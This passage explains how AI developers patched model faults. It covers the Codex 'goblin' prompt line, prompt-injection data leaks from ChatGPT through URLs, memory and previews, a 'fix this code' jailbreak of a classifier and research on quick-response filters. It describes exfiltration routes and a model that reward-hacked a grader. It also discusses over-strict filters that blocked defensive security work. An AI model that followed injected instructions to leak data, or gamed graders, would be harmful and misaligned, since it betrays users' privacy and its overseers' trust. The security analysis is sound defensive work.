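The instruction became public because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, the command-line version of the tool, on GitHub, and that code included the instructions for GPT-5.5. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, quoting Ars Technica, notes that the ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. The ban covered goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creature that was not clearly relevant to the user's question. Willison (2026)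 posted the line on 28 April, a day before OpenAI explained it.

For that day, people had to guess the reason for the line. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* considered whether the words might be a tripwire for detecting prompt injection, but said a tripwire would use more random words. Barron Roth, a Google employee, had better evidence, posting what appeared to be a search of his chats with AI agents running on GPT-5.5 in a different program, OpenClaw, in which at least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the line.

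Outsiders had misread the GPT-4o prompt a year earlier, but they understood the goblin line in the Codex prompt almost immediately because they were asking an easier question, which was what the model did rather than why. A ban on goblins is good evidence that a model talks about goblins, just as a ban on flattery is good evidence that it flatters. Neither ban shows which reward produced the habit, and nobody could have worked out from the Codex prompt that the goblins began with a discontinued personality in ChatGPT. Roth's chats did show that the fault was in the model, since it appeared in a product that OpenAI's line did not cover.

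How much a line like this can suppress depends on what the model has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse cut this to 26.2%, although the original model had accepted none. In another experiment, the same model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat a faulty grader on programming problems. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the prompt did not reduce it. The model cheated 53.6% of the time under that prompt and 49.8% of the time under the one used in training. OpenAI's post does not give goblin rates for Codex with and without its line, so it is hard to tell which result is closer to the line's effect.

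### A fix the user can delete

Codex CLI keeps a copy of its instructions on the user's computer, so OpenAI could offer a command that deletes the lines about goblins for anyone who wanted to "let the creatures run free".

Removing the goblin rule is harmless, but users could just as easily remove a safety rule stored in the same place, or keep an old copy of the program that never had it. A fix on the user's machine works only if the user leaves it in place. It may still protect a willing user from prompt injection, but the developer needs a safeguard on its own servers or in the model to stop a user who wants a forbidden answer.

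The flattery and goblin cases are weak evidence about attackers because neither fault was a security flaw. An attacker gains nothing by making ChatGPT say "goblin", so few people had any reason to search for variants or study the fix for clues. OpenAI could also be unusually open with little risk. It named the reward, the affected training data and the words to look for, and it published the command while GPT-5.5 was still in use. A developer that traced a willingness to help with weapons to one particular reward would have good reason to keep quiet until it had replaced every affected model.

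Of the two faults, flattery is closer to a security problem, because people can exploit a model's tendency to please. Anthropic's staff did this to get discount codes from Claudius. But the harm OpenAI described was to the people the model flattered.

### Testing the repair

The proper test of OpenAI's repair is to run a model trained entirely after it, without an instruction about goblins. OpenAI's figures stop at GPT-5.5 because its post appeared two months before the next model, GPT-5.6, which was introduced on 26 June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*). The post therefore describes the repair but cannot show that it worked.

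OpenAI has since introduced two cheaper models, GPT‑6 Sol and Luna, which it says it trained with methods similar to those it used for the larger GPT‑6 Astra (*Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna*). Shared methods would spread a badly designed reward to a whole family of models at once, just as they spread a good repair.

A low goblin count in these models would be encouraging, but a filter on creature words could produce one by itself. OpenAI found the raccoons and pigeons only when it searched more widely, and answers written by the affected models may contain other habits nobody has thought to look for. Removing the reward should stop training from strengthening those habits, but the next model could still learn them from examples that already contain them. A better test would compare the new models' whole style, including phrases that were never on OpenAI's list, with that of a model from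 before GPT-5.1.

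## ChatGPT data leaks that came back after a fix, 2025–2026

Criminals would pay for a fault that lets them read other people's email. ChatGPT became more exposed to such faults as OpenAI connected it to inboxes, calendars and file stores and let it browse the web for its users. To steal data this way, an attacker needs private information that the model can read, a way to make the model read text the attacker supplies, and a way to get the information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". OpenAI's fixes have mostly closed ways of getting information out, and researchers have kept finding others.

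### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware describes sending an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to Deep Research. When the inbox's owner asked for a report on the day's messages, the agent read the instructions, found an employee's name and address in another email and sent them to Radware's server. The owner did not have to open the email or click on anything, and saw no sign of the leak.

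The attack sent the information out as part of a web address. Anyone who runs a website can see which addresses visitors request, so if an agent adds a private detail to an address and opens it, the site's owner receives the detail. Most earlier attacks of this kind had relied on images that ChatGPT displayed in the user's browser, and OpenAI already checked the addresses of those images. Radware found no comparable check on the pages that Deep Research opened. By Stone's standard for software patches, the image check was not comprehensive, because another part of the product needed the same protection.

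The researchers' first attempts failed because the agent identified the request as malicious. They could fairly easily get the model to treat the task as legitimate office work, but had more trouble getting the browsing tool to open a suspicious address. Deep Research displayed some of its reasoning, which helped them see why attempts were failing. Their final version worked every time in repeated tests.

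Radware reported the flaw in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it only in September. After the fix, ChatGPT would open a web address exactly as given but would not add anything to it, even when explicitly instructed to.

### ZombieAgent

Zvika Babo, one of the two lead researchers on ShadowLeak, soon found a variant. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from composing addresses but not from choosing among complete addresses that an attacker had supplied. ChatGPT followed the new rule and still leaked the information, because its choice of addresses could encode a message.

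Babo found a similar gap in the protection for ChatGPT's memory, a feature that stores facts about a user for later conversations. Because an attacker who can write to the memory can make an attack last, OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the connected service afterwards. Instructions in a file the user shared could also change the memory, so one malicious file might make ChatGPT leak information in every later chat. In another demonstration, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

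Both gaps resemble the incomplete software patches that blocked only the demonstrated attack path. Bugcrowd, which receives security reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days. The fix took 81 days, compared with about seven weeks for ShadowLeak.

### Allowing only public addresses

The new, broader restriction stopped ChatGPT from opening a link from an email unless the link met certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. OpenAI explains the reasoning in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The company runs a program that records addresses it finds on the public web and has no access to anyone's chats or accounts. An address already in that record probably does not contain a secret from the current conversation. For example, an address with a user's medical details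 added to the end almost certainly won't be in the record.

ChatGPT can open a recorded address automatically. If an address isn't recorded, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the same mechanism covers Deep Research and Atlas, the company's web browser.

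OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead, but many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses. The security company Tenable had already exploited this. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's earlier check always accepted links from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, although those links could forward a request to any site that Bing listed. A strict list could also make users less careful, because they tend to click through warnings when they see too many.

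A smaller version of the ZombieAgent gap remains. Attackers can publish pages, wait for OpenAI to record them, and learn something from which ones ChatGPT opens. Even its choice between two public pages can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. Johann Rehberger, who had tested Grok for prompt injection, notes in his Embrace The Red blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its technical paper. He proposes stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would limit how much it could leak. He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about OpenAI's safeguard and leave it out of new features.

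### Whether the fix led to the variant

Rehberger had described the idea behind ZombieAgent nearly two years before Babo reported it. He first told OpenAI about leaks through images in April 2023. The company introduced its image check that December, and he examined it the same morning. He tried choosing among ready-made addresses, a trick he called obvious, and nine of his 36 test addresses got through, as he reported in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. The check also did not yet cover ChatGPT's iPhone app, which remained open to the original attack.

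Tenable's *HackedGPT* used the same idea, combined with Bing's forwarding links. The order of events limits who could have learned from whom. The publication dates for Radware's two findings come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* and Radware's (2026) announcement of ZombieAgent.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI introduces its image check, and Rehberger publishes the workaround |
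| 10 December 2024 | Tenable reports a way past the check to OpenAI |
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak to OpenAI |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI fixes ShadowLeak |
| 18 September 2025 | Radware publishes ShadowLeak |
| 26 September 2025 | Radware reports ZombieAgent to OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Tenable publishes its version of the workaround |
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent |
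| 8 January 2026 | Radware publishes ZombieAgent |

Babo reported his variant before Tenable published, and Tenable published before Radware, so neither Babo nor Tenable could have taken the idea from the other's public account, though either could have read Rehberger's 2023 post. Tenable learned of similar work by Rehberger only after sending OpenAI its report in December 2024. But its advisory on that report covers only the forwarding links, so Tenable may have thought of choosing among ready-made addresses later.

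The August fix must have helped Babo somewhat. OpenAI had not announced it, but he could see from ChatGPT's refusals that the model would open a complete address but not alter one, so he knew that a variant had to avoid asking for alterations. Radware presents his method as a way around that restriction, and he had not needed such an indirect method before the fix.

Babo would probably have found the weakness even without the fix, as long as he kept testing. He already knew that ChatGPT obeyed instructions in emails and could contact outside servers, and the workaround was public. Rehberger and Tenable had found it while testing a different safeguard, which suggests that people readily think of it when they run into a restriction on web addresses. This is an inference, because Radware does not explain how Babo thought of it.

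Neither Radware nor Tenable identifies a victim outside its own tests. Pascal Geenens, a Radware executive, said attackers were "already exploiting" the blind spot behind ZombieAgent, but the passage quoted in eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* gives no example. OpenAI says prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" but could become more harmful, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. Neither Radware nor OpenAI is neutral, because Radware sells protection against these attacks and OpenAI sells the product under attack.

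### Instructions and data in one stream

ChatGPT followed commands in the emails because, as David C warned, a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream, and none of these fixes changed that. A developer can mark where an email begins and ends, and train the model not to follow commands inside it. But the markers are part of the same stream, and how reliably the model acts on them depends on its training.

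Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email would not work either, because users often want it to follow those instructions. Someone might ask an assistant to read a manager's email and do what it requests. The model has to judge which requests the user would approve of, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement, as Radware did by making its request look like office work.

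A barrier between two models can fail if text passes across it. Tenable found that ChatGPT often used another model to read web pages, and that this second model had no access to the user's memories or conversation. A malicious page could manipulate the second model but could not get private data from it. However, the second model's answer became part of the conversation that ChatGPT read. If the page got the second model to include an instruction in its answer, ChatGPT, which did have access to the private data, might follow that instruction.

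Other companies' assistants have had the same kind of leak. Rehberger also reported the image problem to Microsoft in 2023, and Microsoft addressed it that May by generally preventing images from loading in Bing Chat. In 2026 Ayush Paul found a hole in the tool that Claude uses to open web pages, whose design had impressed Willison. The companies wrote their products separately, so the recurrence suggests a shared cause. Tenable also attributes the weakness to how language models process input, and does not expect a systematic fix soon.

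### Training the Atlas agent against new attacks

The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser can click and type on websites as its user would, so a successful prompt injection could do more than leak data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how the company tries to find new injections before outsiders do.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker, rewarding it when an injection worked. Reinforcement learning suits attacks in which the agent must take many steps and success becomes clear only at the end. While planning an attack, the model can submit a draft to a simulator, which runs the target agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final version. Radware had benefited from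 seeing parts of Deep Research's reasoning, but OpenAI's attacker has access to its target's full reasoning, which the company does not show to outsiders.

Some of the attacks the system found took tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

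When the attacker finds a new type of injection, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and keep to the user's request. The company also uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, its instructions to the model and the restrictions around the model. When OpenAI published the account, it had already released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. It planned to put techniques seen in real attacks through the same process.

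Training the model to distrust injected instructions goes further than banning one kind of web address, because the model may then resist some instructions it has never seen. But it still reads everything as one stream, and an adaptive attacker can look for whatever the training missed. OpenAI's account gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compares the problem to scams against people and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

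OpenAI also advises users to give the agent narrow tasks and to keep it logged out of websites when a task does not require an account. An agent that is not logged in to an email account cannot send a resignation letter from it, even if it reads instructions to do so.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI made a stricter version of this approach into an optional setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for large organisations in February, and a June update extended it to personal accounts. Lockdown Mode turns off Deep Research and agent mode. It also limits browsing to saved copies of pages, so browsing sends no requests to outside websites. OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, meaning they do not depend on how the model behaves. Instructions in an email can still cause the model to try to contact a server, but it has no working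 tool for doing so.

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting is meant to stop data from leaving, which is the last stage of a theft. Injections can still reach the model, so a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The setting also removes much of what people use agents for, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said it was "not meant for everyone". Willison (2026) took its existence to mean that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting data.

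The security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page inside a conversation, and OpenAI runs these previews in a sandbox, a closed-off area that cannot read the user's account data or contact other sites without permission. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), OpenAI blocked direct attempts by a preview to open a new window, but a preview could still open one indirectly. That window was outside the sandbox and could send out the contents of a chat, which in the desktop app could happen without a click. It could also show a fake update to trick the user into installing malware.

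OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and The Hacker News reported it on 5 November. The fix was made on OpenAI's own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Attackers who read about the bypass in November were therefore too late to use it. OpenAI had also fixed ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent before they were publicly reported.

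The bypass came from an overly generous permission, an ordinary programming mistake, and was not a variant of ZombieAgent. A programmer could correct it without changing how the model reads text. One advantage of limiting what an agent can do is that engineers know how to find and repair such mistakes, but they have to find them in every feature through which data could leak. When OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode in June, it warned of leaks through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. About a week before the Check Point report, another company, Parameter Labs, published a different flaw in the same preview feature that let an attacker take over the account of anyone who opened a shared chat and clicked on the preview.

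The tea shop's problem was easier because it could move its secret out of the assistant's reach, whereas an assistant that answers questions about someone's email has to be able to read the email.

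## The Claude Fable 5 classifier fix, 2026

A model must be able to find flaws in software to repair it, and an attacker can use the same ability to break in. Because of this overlap, the US government restricted Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, three days after its release. Anthropic responded with a retrained safety classifier. Two months later, it released a successor model that was allowed to do much of what the new classifier had blocked.

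Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5, which relies on classifiers to prevent people from using those skills.

### From release to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
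|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
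| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass first. The government learned of it when Jassy mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

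The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that night.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. If the source is right, withdrawing the model was the only realistic way to comply, because 90 minutes is far too short to retrain and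 test a classifier.

### How the safety margin works

Fable 5's safeguard against hacking had two stages at launch, according to SC Media. The first looked for signs of misuse in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request. A classifier then decided whether to block the requests that the first stage had flagged. When it blocked one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and said that its classifiers triggered fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions.

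Suppose, as a simplification, that a classifier gives each request x a score s(x) from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and blocks the request if

s(x) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. A harmful request that scores below t is a miss, and a harmless one that scores t or more is a false positive. Lowering t reduces the misses and adds false positives. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

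The invented figures below show how the cost can grow. They assume 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 60 | 30 | 20,000 |
| 40 | 10 | 60,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 stops another 70 harmful requests but blocks another 15,000 harmless ones, about 214 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 40 stops only 20 more and blocks another 2,000 harmless requests for each of them. A developer can avoid this trade-off only with a classifier that better separates the scores of harmful and harmless requests.

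The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If clever wording lowers a dangerous request's score from 90 to 70, a filter with a threshold of 80 will let it through, but one with a threshold of 60 will still catch it. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if the only requests it gets past the filter are inside the margin or slightly beyond it, and it put Amazon's bypass in this group. By the end of June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief test before the launch.

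### What the bypass produced

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She described it on 14 June in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had given three Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but agreed when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

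Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. People who protect software find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and she thought help with this work was the most valuable kind a model could give them. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse at defence.

An attacker could use the same help, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The test scripts may also have resembled attacks. A good test of a security patch is an input that does damage in the old program and none in the new one, which is how Brumley and colleagues defined an exploit in 2008. Anthropic reported that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may have been one of the scripts that Moussouris described.

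Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

These results are good evidence that the work in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had used public or planted flaws that weaker models could also find. With harder code, the same request might have drawn on skills that only the Mythos model has. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such skills, but a comparison on easy flaws isn't enough to establish this.

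### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as the same kind of threat because none had reached Mythos's level.

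This partly answers Anthropic's point about weaker models. The government was worried about the skills the filter was meant to block, and Amazon had got something past the filter within two days of the launch. A foreign intelligence service would have more time and more reason to keep trying. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the bypass or pausing access.

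In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a jailbreak, and said that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before launch and approved its release.

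Other critics objected to the process. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner accepted that some export restrictions on leading AI models might be justified but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

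Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan note that many experts know of no way to build these for any model, and Anthropic had said much the same at launch. Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly would have trouble with code repair, because a program's maintainer and someone who wants to break into it can send the same file with the same request.

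The government eventually accepted less. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and promised officials earlier access to new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, it is unclear how much safety the fix added. Anthropic had spent more than two weeks on a fix for behaviour it regarded as routine defensive work.

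### What a block rate of over 99% measures

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. An attacker can try more than once, however. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

or about 63% for 100 attempts. This probably overstates the danger. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company also keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

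The larger uncertainty is whether the classifier blocks variants of Amazon's technique, since a block rate for one technique is weak evidence about others. Simple automatic rewording partly defeated the safeguard that OpenAI apparently added to GPT-3.5 in November 2023, and Anthropic gives no block rate for reworded versions of Amazon's technique. Its figure would be more informative alongside block rates for variants that the classifier's developers had never seen and for ordinary requests to repair code.

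That last figure matters because the closest variants of this bypass are routine requests from programmers. A filter for persona jailbreaks can at least look for a long description of a character with no rules, but a filter for this technique has to pick out requests in which repairing a program also reveals a dangerous flaw, and many ordinary repairs do that. Extending the filter to more variants will therefore block more of Fable 5's normal work.

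It is also unclear how much the fix hinders an attacker, because blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws. The fix makes a real difference only when a flaw is too hard for Opus 4.8 or Opus 4.8 refuses the request.

One researcher reported a bypass after the fix, though it was apparently not a variant of Amazon's. Alec Armbruster wrote on 1 July that Fable 5 would still help plan an attack on internet-connected devices with known weaknesses if he presented the request as hypothetical defensive research. He said he had found this weeks before the suspension and saw no change when he tested it again. He also said that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and another model had refused or failed, which would mean that Fable 5's safeguards were weaker than theirs in this case. *Fable 5 still helps plan cyberattacks after its big comeback, researcher claims*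 (Sharma, 2026) covered the claim before anyone had confirmed it or Anthropic had responded. If the claim is true, the new classifier fixed the bypass that had alarmed the government but not the one Armbruster found.

### Who pays for the false positives

Security workers complained about Fable 5's filters before the suspension. According to the experts' letter, people in the field joked about the filters on launch day. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that terms central to defensive work triggered the fallback far more often than Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate" would suggest.

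Anthropic's figure was the share of all sessions in which a classifier intervened, rightly or wrongly, not the false positive rate. Most sessions had nothing to do with security. If 4% of sessions involved security work and every one of them triggered a fallback, security professionals would find the model almost unusable for their work, but the overall figure could still be below 5%.

The June fix added to this burden. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published on 2 July, Moussouris replied that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Organisations could avoid the filters by getting access to Mythos 5, but she expected that most would never qualify, including those that most needed help. Attackers could still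 use foreign or open-weight models, which American export controls do not cover.

A fallback inconveniences the user less than a refusal, since Opus 4.8 can often do the job. But Opus 4.8 does it less well, and the user has paid for a better model. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If defenders switch to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's caution does little to improve safety.

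### How Anthropic loosened the filters

At launch, Anthropic used an even broader filter for biology, which blocked almost every question on the subject, including ones about symptoms and lab results. The company did this because it judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

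On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should block and allow, and asked a range of experts to comment. They produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer everyday medical and educational questions, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

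Fallbacks can drop because a classifier has become better at telling requests apart or because its developer has made it less strict. Anthropic says that the new classifier recognises finer differences between harmless questions and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad purposes. It also says that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier missed requests it should have caught, either before or after the update, so the 85% figure measures the benefit to users but not the change in safety.

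Anthropic also loosened its cyber filters, starting with another model, Opus 5, released in July. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone could use it to look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

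Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and was similarly allowed to look for software flaws but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic still redirected penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the scanning of compiled programs to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of this reduction came from the rule change. If Anthropic blocked a request to look for flaws in August but permitted it in September, the request no longer counts as an intervention, even if the classifier is no better at judging who sent it.

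By September, Fable 5's successor was therefore allowed to do most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, though the exploit demonstration was still forbidden. This supports Moussouris's view that the June fix was aimed at useful work, and suggests that the fix was temporary, whatever Anthropic intended at the time. Anthropic tested the new safeguards and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the worst grade on a scale it had drafted.

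The September rules also simplify the classifier's task, because it is much easier to check whether a request involves source code or a compiled program than whether the sender is honest. The distinction is useful because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version, as in patch diffing. It is less useful for open-source software, where both sides have the source.

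### What outsiders could learn from the fix

The general idea of the bypass was public before the fix existed. Anthropic described it in its statement on 12 June, and Moussouris gave more detail two days later, more than two weeks before the new classifier went into use. This would normally have helped attackers, but Fable 5 was offline for everyone, so nobody could try the bypass on it until the fix was in place. Software vendors can almost never switch off every copy of a vulnerable program while they repair it. Other companies' models were still available, but programmers were already using those to repair code.

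After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers were meant to block and allow. The list sorted requests into four groups: prohibited (such as writing malware), high-risk dual use (such as developing exploits), low-risk dual use (such as looking for flaws that other models could already find) and benign (such as debugging). The classifiers blocked some of the low-risk dual-use requests.

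Outsiders could learn much more about the filter's purpose from the list than from a few refusals. A security team could use it to work out which tasks to give to another model. An attacker could see which kinds of work Anthropic tried hardest to stop and which it preferred to let through. The list did not show where the classifier made mistakes, and Anthropic published neither its training data nor its threshold. Outsiders also could not compare the classifier's old and new versions line by line, as they could with Grok's prompts.

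They could still learn by trying, because the sender can see from the notice that comes with each fallback whether the classifier was triggered. Moussouris said that the presence or absence of a refusal is "likely an info leak" in itself. Removing the notice would make probing harder, but honest users would then not know that a weaker model had answered them.

Nobody is known to have used the description of the fix, or the list, to find a new way past the filters. Armbruster says he found his method before the suspension, so it could not have come from either.

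### Whether there is a cause to remove

The new classifier was a surface patch by design, because it left the model's skill at finding flaws intact. Fable 5.1 later used this kind of skill openly. A root-cause repair would have to remove something other than that skill, and it isn't obvious what.

One candidate is the skill itself, which a developer could try to train away or avoid teaching. Anthropic has tried the second. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company says it deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but the model improved at them anyway as it became more capable in general. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them. This gives some hope that a developer can hold back exploitation, the more dangerous half of the skill, although other differences between the two models might explain the gap. It gives little hope of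 holding back the ability to find flaws, which Amazon's researchers mostly used, because a model that understands a program well enough to improve it will notice some of its flaws.

A second candidate is the model's lack of information about who is asking. The tea shop solved a similar problem by having its checkout apply the discount for anyone logged in as staff. Anthropic similarly offers the Mythos models, with fewer restrictions, to organisations it has vetted. Vetting deals with the ambiguity more directly than any reading of the request could, but somebody has to decide whom to trust. Before the June order, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Herrera and Nolan cite reports that officials suspected that a South Korean firm on the list had ties to China. Vetting also doesn't help the small organisations that Moussouris expected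 to miss out.

"The models' capabilities are not what make them dangerous," Moussouris wrote on 2 July. "The bugs are." Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first because even an attacker with the best model cannot exploit a repaired flaw, though a repair protects only the people who have installed it.

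## Experiments on patching a filter from a few examples

Anthropic published a block rate for Amazon's technique but none for reworded versions of it. About a year and a half earlier, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had tested whether a filter retrained on a few jailbreaks would also stop others like them. Outsiders had broken some of the best defences of the time within hours of release, so the researchers proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind, rather than look for a perfect defence. Their results make the strongest case for quick fixes, because the filter stopped far more attacks than the few it was retrained on.

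### From one jailbreak to a thousand

The method starts with a jailbreak that has worked. A language model summarises its strategy, then writes new prompts that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation, and they attempted it 1,000 times for each strategy. They added an equal number of harmless prompts and retrained a filter on the whole set.

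If the tea shop did this after the French leak, a model would start from the one French message and write hundreds more in French, asking for other things the assistant should withhold, such as supplier prices or customers' addresses. The shop would add hundreds of ordinary French questions about tea so that the filter did not learn to block every French message.

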